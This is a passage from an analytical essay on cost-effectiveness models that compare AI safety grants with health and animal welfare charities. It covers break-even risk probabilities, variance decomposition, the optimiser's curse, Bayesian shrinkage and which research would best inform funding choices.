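Carlsmith's original estimate and the median answer of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were both 5%. The superforecasters who worked through Carlsmith's premises gave 1%. The third figure lies between that 1% and the 0.12% that the sceptics gave in the adversarial collaboration.

The break-even probability is the grant's cost divided by the rival's cost per death, the fraction of risk removed and the number of people:

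10,000,000 / (5,000 × 0.00001 × 8,200,000,000) ≈ 2.4%

The grant ranks above the health charity on Carlsmith's or the AI researchers' risk estimate, but below it on the superforecasters'. If the grant removes ten times as much of the risk, the break-even risk falls to 0.24%. All three estimates in the table then favour the grant, but the sceptics' 0.12% still favours the health charity.

With this test, a donor only has to decide whether p is above or below 2.4%, not settle on a value. But the estimate they use has to cover the same outcome as the example, which counts only deaths. Carlsmith's 5% also includes takeovers that people survive. If about a quarter of takeovers lead to extinction, as Ryan Greenblatt guesses, 5% becomes 1.25%, and the health charity ranks higher.

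The break-even also depends on the unit. If a child saved by the health charity lives another 60 years and the average person alive today has 30 left, counting life-years instead of deaths doubles the break-even to 4.9%. Neither adjustment depends on how dangerous AI is, but each eliminates all or nearly all of the grant's lead at 5%.

The next table gives break-even probabilities for the same grant, with benefits measured in life-years. For hen campaigns, it uses the earlier figures of about 900 DALYs per $1,000 at the median welfare range and 7 if welfare is proportional to neuron count.

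| Rival | People alive now | Next 150 years | People alive now, grant ten times as effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health charity at $5,000 a life | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0.49% |
| Hen campaigns, median welfare range | None | 73% | 37% |
| Hen campaigns, proportional to neurons | 2.8% | 0.6% | 0.28% |

"None" means that the grant would be less cost-effective than its rival even if catastrophe were certain without it. A model that also lowers the value of other causes as the risk rises will always have a break-even below 100%, because a certain and immediate catastrophe would make every other cause worthless. The Cross-Cause Fund's original rule, which cuts the value of every rival by X% for an X% risk, changes "None" to 79%. It barely affects the low break-evens, where it cuts a rival's value by only 2% or 5%.

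Some models have no break-even probability. If a model counts the whole future and assumes a constant risk that comes entirely from AI, the risk estimate p cancels out. If a model squares small chances of making a difference, even a risk of 100% may not be enough to break even.

### Splitting the variance

A modeller can estimate how much each uncertain input contributes to the spread of a simulation's results. This is easy when the inputs multiply together and vary independently, because the variance of the result's logarithm is then the sum of the variances of the inputs' logarithms. If each input's distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, its share of the total variance is proportional to the square of its range in orders of magnitude.

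Suppose p ranges from 2% to 25%, a factor of 12.5, and tractability varies by a factor of 100, like the guess at the centre of Denkenberger and colleagues' model. If only people alive now count, V might vary by a factor of two. Tractability then accounts for 76% of the variance, p for 23% and V for about 2%. If V instead ranges from counting only people alive now to counting the whole future after a time of perils, a factor of about 3,300, V accounts for 70% of the variance, tractability for 23% and p for 7%.

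These shares depend on the ranges the modeller chose and are no longer well defined if p and tractability are correlated. A modeller using the CCM should also split the variance of a project's average benefit instead of the variance between individual runs. Most of the variance between runs comes from whether the project happened, by chance, to prevent a catastrophe in that run, and research on the inputs would not remove it.

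An input can also cause most of the variance in a model's results without affecting the ranking. If an AI grant might be anywhere from 1,000 to a million times as cost-effective as bed nets, the estimate is very uncertain, but the grant ranks above nets across the whole range.

### Which inputs can reverse a ranking

At a 5% risk, the invented grant averts about twice as many deaths as the health charity, so it would have to lose about half of its value to fall behind. The grant yields about 12 life-years per $1,000, compared with 900 DALYs for hen campaigns at the median welfare range, so it would have to be 73 times as good to overtake them. The table shows whether changing each input alone, within the range found in the earlier sections, could change either ranking.

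| Input | Range of published figures | Orders of magnitude | Can it put the grant behind the health charity? | Can it put the grant ahead of hen campaigns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI catastrophe | 0.00002% to 77% | 6.6 | Yes, below 2.4% | No |
| Tractability | $10 million to $1.2 trillion per 0.01 points | 5.1 | Yes, above $4.1 billion | Yes, below $27 million |
| Value of survival | People alive now to 10^70 lives | 60 | No | Yes, above 18 trillion life-years |
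| Hens' welfare range | 0.002 to 0.869 | 2.6 | Does not apply | Yes, below 0.0045 |

The width of a parameter's range is a poor guide to how much it affects the ranking. The welfare range of hens has the narrowest span in the table, yet varying it can put the grant ahead of the campaigns. The probability of catastrophe spans more than six orders of magnitude, but nearly all of that span lies below the starting value of 5%. Since the probability can't exceed 100%, raising it can increase the grant's value at most twentyfold.

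The lowest estimates of p should also carry little weight in this comparison, because few people give them and numbers this small are easy to get wrong. *Predictable updating about AI risk* gives 0.00002% as one in five hundred thousand, and a commenter corrected this to one in fifty million, but the right figure is one in five million. Varying p within the narrower range of 2% to 25% can only just put the grant behind the health charity. Varying tractability can easily do so, but the tractability estimates are in percentage points, so their range includes some disagreement about p.

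The highest figure for the value of survival comes from the discussion of the CCM, where Zach Stein-Perlman suggested treating survival of the time of perils as worth 10^70 happy human lives. Vasco Grilo replied that, with today's population and life expectancy, that total would require a later extinction risk of about 10^-60 per century. Stein-Perlman expected a much larger population and a later risk of practically zero, and thought that such futures would contribute most of the expected value even if they were unlikely. A far smaller value, 18 trillion life-years, would be enough for the grant to overtake the hen campaigns. That is about 2,200 years at the present population.

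The break-even point also depends on how cost-effective the alternative to AI work is, which is uncertain too. In the comments on Nenadov Webster's account of the Cross-Cause Fund's first payout, Laura Duffy explained how Rethink Priorities had estimated what cage-free campaigns achieve. The Humane League reported freeing two hens per dollar. Duffy multiplied this by 6 to 15, because campaigns bring changes forward by several years, then subtracted 70%, a rough guess, for diminishing returns. Combining the result with an estimate from Animal Charity Evaluators gave 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29. Moving from one end of that range to the other changes any break-even point against hen campaigns eightfold.

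### The optimiser's curse

Every estimate contains some error, so a donor who picks the project with the highest estimate will probably pick one that was overestimated, even if the estimates are right on average. This effect, called the optimiser's curse, grows as the evidence gets weaker.

Suppose ten health projects and ten AI safety projects all do the same amount of good. The health estimates are typically off by about a quarter, and the AI estimates by a factor of ten. The highest of ten estimates will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value, so the top health project will look about 1.4 times as good as it is, and the top AI project about 35 times. A donor who compares these two equally good projects will think the AI project is about 24 times as cost-effective.

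There is reason to suspect this kind of error in the CCM's published results. The small AI misuse project came first and scored more than 150 times as high as the small misalignment project, mainly because of guesses about the two projects. Donors cannot escape the optimizer's curse by avoiding models. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that informal thinking about where to give can also combine uncertainty, possible bias and something like a search for the best option.

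### Shrinking weak estimates

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which means adjusting an estimate towards a prior, as Michael Dickens did in the 2016 spreadsheet. The best-known case for it is GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), by co-founder Holden Karnofsky.

Karnofsky begins by observing that most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. BeerAdvocate handled the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average score, which was 3.66 at the time. Under that rule, three five-star reviews give a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70.

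For charities, Karnofsky proposed averaging the prior and the estimate, with weights in inverse proportion to their variances. Take a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of X that is so rough that its error is as large as X itself. The adjusted value is:

X / (X² + 1)

An estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 becomes 0.001, so the larger claim ends up worth less than the smaller one. Under a cruder discount, a big enough claim always wins, because someone who gives a claim of one million a 99.99% chance of being worthless still values it at 100. Karnofsky was responding to, among others, people who held that charities working to prevent extinction must be the best because any imaginable probability of success would be high enough.

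Toby Ord pointed out in the comments that the argument applied to raw estimates, not to maximising expected value, because the right expected value already includes the adjustment. Ord also thought a normal or log-normal prior was wrong for extreme claims. A normal prior treats a value ten standard deviations above the mean as about 10^22 times less likely than the mean, so almost no evidence could establish it. Under a prior that gives extreme values more probability, a large estimate can keep much more of its value after the adjustment.

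In a follow-up, GiveWell suggested that donors could set a minimum estimated cost-effectiveness and, among the options that meet it, give more weight to the strength of the evidence than to the size of the estimate. By that rule, the hypothetical AI grant's twofold lead over the health charity at a 5% risk is no reason to prefer it.

### How quickly forecasts lose their value

AI safety estimates that count future generations rely on forecasts that span centuries. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* tries to measure how much less weight a forecast deserves as its time horizon grows.

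The study uses eight trials of development programmes, including cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy. A statistical method predicts each programme's later results from its early ones, over periods of 1 to 20 years, and the study compares the predictions with what happened. It then assumes that the error keeps growing in a straight line beyond 20 years, and that the prior for the effect in any year has a mean of zero and the same variance. The weight on a forecast for year t is then:

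weight = 1 / (1 + error variance at t / prior variance)

The summary gives 561 years as the time after which a forecast keeps 10% of its value, and 6,168 years for 1%. The introduction on the same page gives 1,600 and 18,000 years. Rethink Priorities estimates that the error variance grows by 0.0026 a year in a simple comparison and by 0.0009 when it compares only forecasts of the same outcome. The ratio between these rates nearly matches the ratio between the two pairs of figures, so the pairs probably come from different versions of the calculation. The 95% intervals for both rates include zero, so the data don't clearly show that error grows at all within 20 years.

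These weights would still change a cross-cause ranking. With the slower growth in error, a forecast loses half of its value after about 180 years, and a constant annual benefit over 1,000 years keeps about a third of its total. With the faster growth, the same benefit keeps about a sixth. The CCM's AI misalignment megaproject averaged 1,611 DALYs per $1,000 over roughly 1,000 years, so the weights would reduce its average to about 540 or 290. Both figures are below the 714 for cage-free campaigns and far above those for the health projects. The true reduction would be somewhat smaller, because the risk of later extinction concentrates the benefits in the earlier centuries.

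The same adjustment is too weak to offset the largest claims about the future. At long horizons, the weight on an estimate falls in inverse proportion to time, but a population spreading through space grows with the cube of time, so the adjusted value of each year still grows with the square of time. If the prior variance grows as fast as the error, the weight stops falling. That assumption is reasonable for extinction, because preventing it would have enormous effects in every later century, whereas the effects of a cash grant probably fade. Rethink Priorities says that relaxing its assumptions could change the results significantly.

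### When the prior decides

Shrinkage makes the result depend on the prior, and Karnofsky accepted that priors are hard to justify. BeerAdvocate gave no reason for adding ten average reviews instead of one or a hundred, and Karnofsky believed that the site's rankings had changed dramatically when it changed the number. BeerAdvocate could at least calculate the average score of its beers. For a deworming charity, the relevant average might be that of deworming charities, health charities or all charities, and nobody has those figures. A prior for AI safety work is even harder to justify, because there is no record of past attempts to prevent human extinction by AI.

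In the comments on Karnofsky's post, David Barry showed how much can depend on the width of a prior. He assumed that an estimate of $100 per life saved described a charity in the top 5%. The typical charity then saves a life for $260 if the middle 95% of charities differ by a factor of ten, and for $4,500 if they differ by a factor of 10,000. The second assumption justifies much more scepticism about a new charity's claims.

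The invented AI grant is just as sensitive. If the health charity's effect is set at 1, the grant has a raw value of about 2 at a 5% risk. If the typical AI safety grant is worth 0.1, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and the estimate's error has the same standard deviation, then the prior and the estimate get equal weight on a logarithmic scale. The adjusted median is 0.45, which puts the grant behind the charity. But the possible values extend much further above the median than below it, so the mean is 1.7, which puts the grant ahead. A donor who maximises expected value should use the mean.

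A prior with a standard deviation of only half an order of magnitude is not obviously unreasonable either, and it lowers the mean to 0.31, or about $16,000 per death averted. The estimate then gets a fifth of the weight, so multiplying p by ten makes the grant only 1.6 times as good, and the grant still ranks lower even if catastrophe is certain.

For the far future, the dispute is over how much probability the prior should give to extremely large numbers of lives. Grilo noted that under a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1, a common choice, the probability density at 10^70 lives is 10^-40 of the density at 10^50. The two values are therefore far from equally plausible under that distribution, even though both are unimaginably large. A prior that spreads its probability evenly over orders of magnitude avoids this steep fall, but the expected value depends on where the modeller sets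 the upper limit.

Karnofsky concluded that intuition does better than a formula when the inputs are this rough, and that people should check those intuitions through open discussion. According to Coverage Critic, Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote about the optimiser's curse at around the same time, called the Bayesian correction straightforward. For AI safety, Karnofsky's doubts about the formula are better founded. A modeller can still learn something by trying several priors. If the ranking holds under every prior that a critic would accept, the weak evidence matters less, but in the example the ranking changes between two priors.

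### What research would help most

Research on an input is worth paying for only if the answer could change what the donor funds. A donor is choosing between the $10 million grant and the health charity, which averts 2,000 deaths with the same money, and thinks p is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The grant averts 2,460 deaths on average, so the donor funds it. If the donor could learn p first, they would fund the health charity at 1% and the grant at 5%, averting 3,050 deaths on average. Learning p would therefore avert 590 more deaths on average, which is worth about $3 million at the health charity's cost per death averted.

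Now suppose the donor is sure that p is 3% but unsure about tractability, with the grant equally likely to remove 0.02 or 1.98 parts in 100,000 of the risk. The grant still averts 2,460 deaths on average, and knowing the true figure would raise the average number of deaths the donor averts to about 3,435. That information is worth 975 deaths averted, or about $4.9 million. Better evidence on tractability is therefore worth more than better evidence on p, but less than twice as much, even though the uncertainty about tractability covers a factor of 99 and the uncertainty about p only a factor of five. This is because once the grant averts fewer deaths than the health charity, the size of the shortfall makes no difference to the donor's choice.

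Evidence on tractability can also help a donor choose among grants that address the same danger. A better estimate of p, the probability of catastrophe, changes the value of all these grants by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the choice. A donor who has already decided to support AI safety therefore gets almost nothing from another survey on p, but may get a lot from learning which projects work.

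If the only people who count are those alive now and hens have the median welfare range, no value of p changes a donor's choice between the grant and hen campaigns, so research on p would not help that donor choose. Better evidence on welfare ranges could help a great deal, though.

Some research would improve estimates of both p and tractability. For example, tests of whether people can contain a misaligned AI would help estimate p and also show which safety methods work. But for most users of these models, tractability is the better target for further research, because its range is wide enough that even crude evidence could narrow it. Rethink Priorities likewise suggests that clarifying the extreme values of the CCM's inputs may be particularly important and neglected.

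How much is worth spending on a model depends on how much money it is used to allocate. Rethink Priorities argues that when a model is used to allocate hundreds of millions of dollars, a 0.001% improvement could justify spending a million dollars on modelling. That is an arithmetic mistake, since 0.001% of $200 million is $2,000. Recovering a million dollars would take a 0.5% improvement, which is still modest if the causes differ in cost-effectiveness by orders of magnitude.

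A funder could learn about tractability by following up old grants. It could ask whether AI developers adopted the methods the grants paid for, how much later the developers would have found those methods anyway, and whether the methods reduce dangerous behaviour in current systems. If no developer has used a project's methods after several years, the project probably belongs near the bottom of the tractability range, and a funder can learn that without knowing p.
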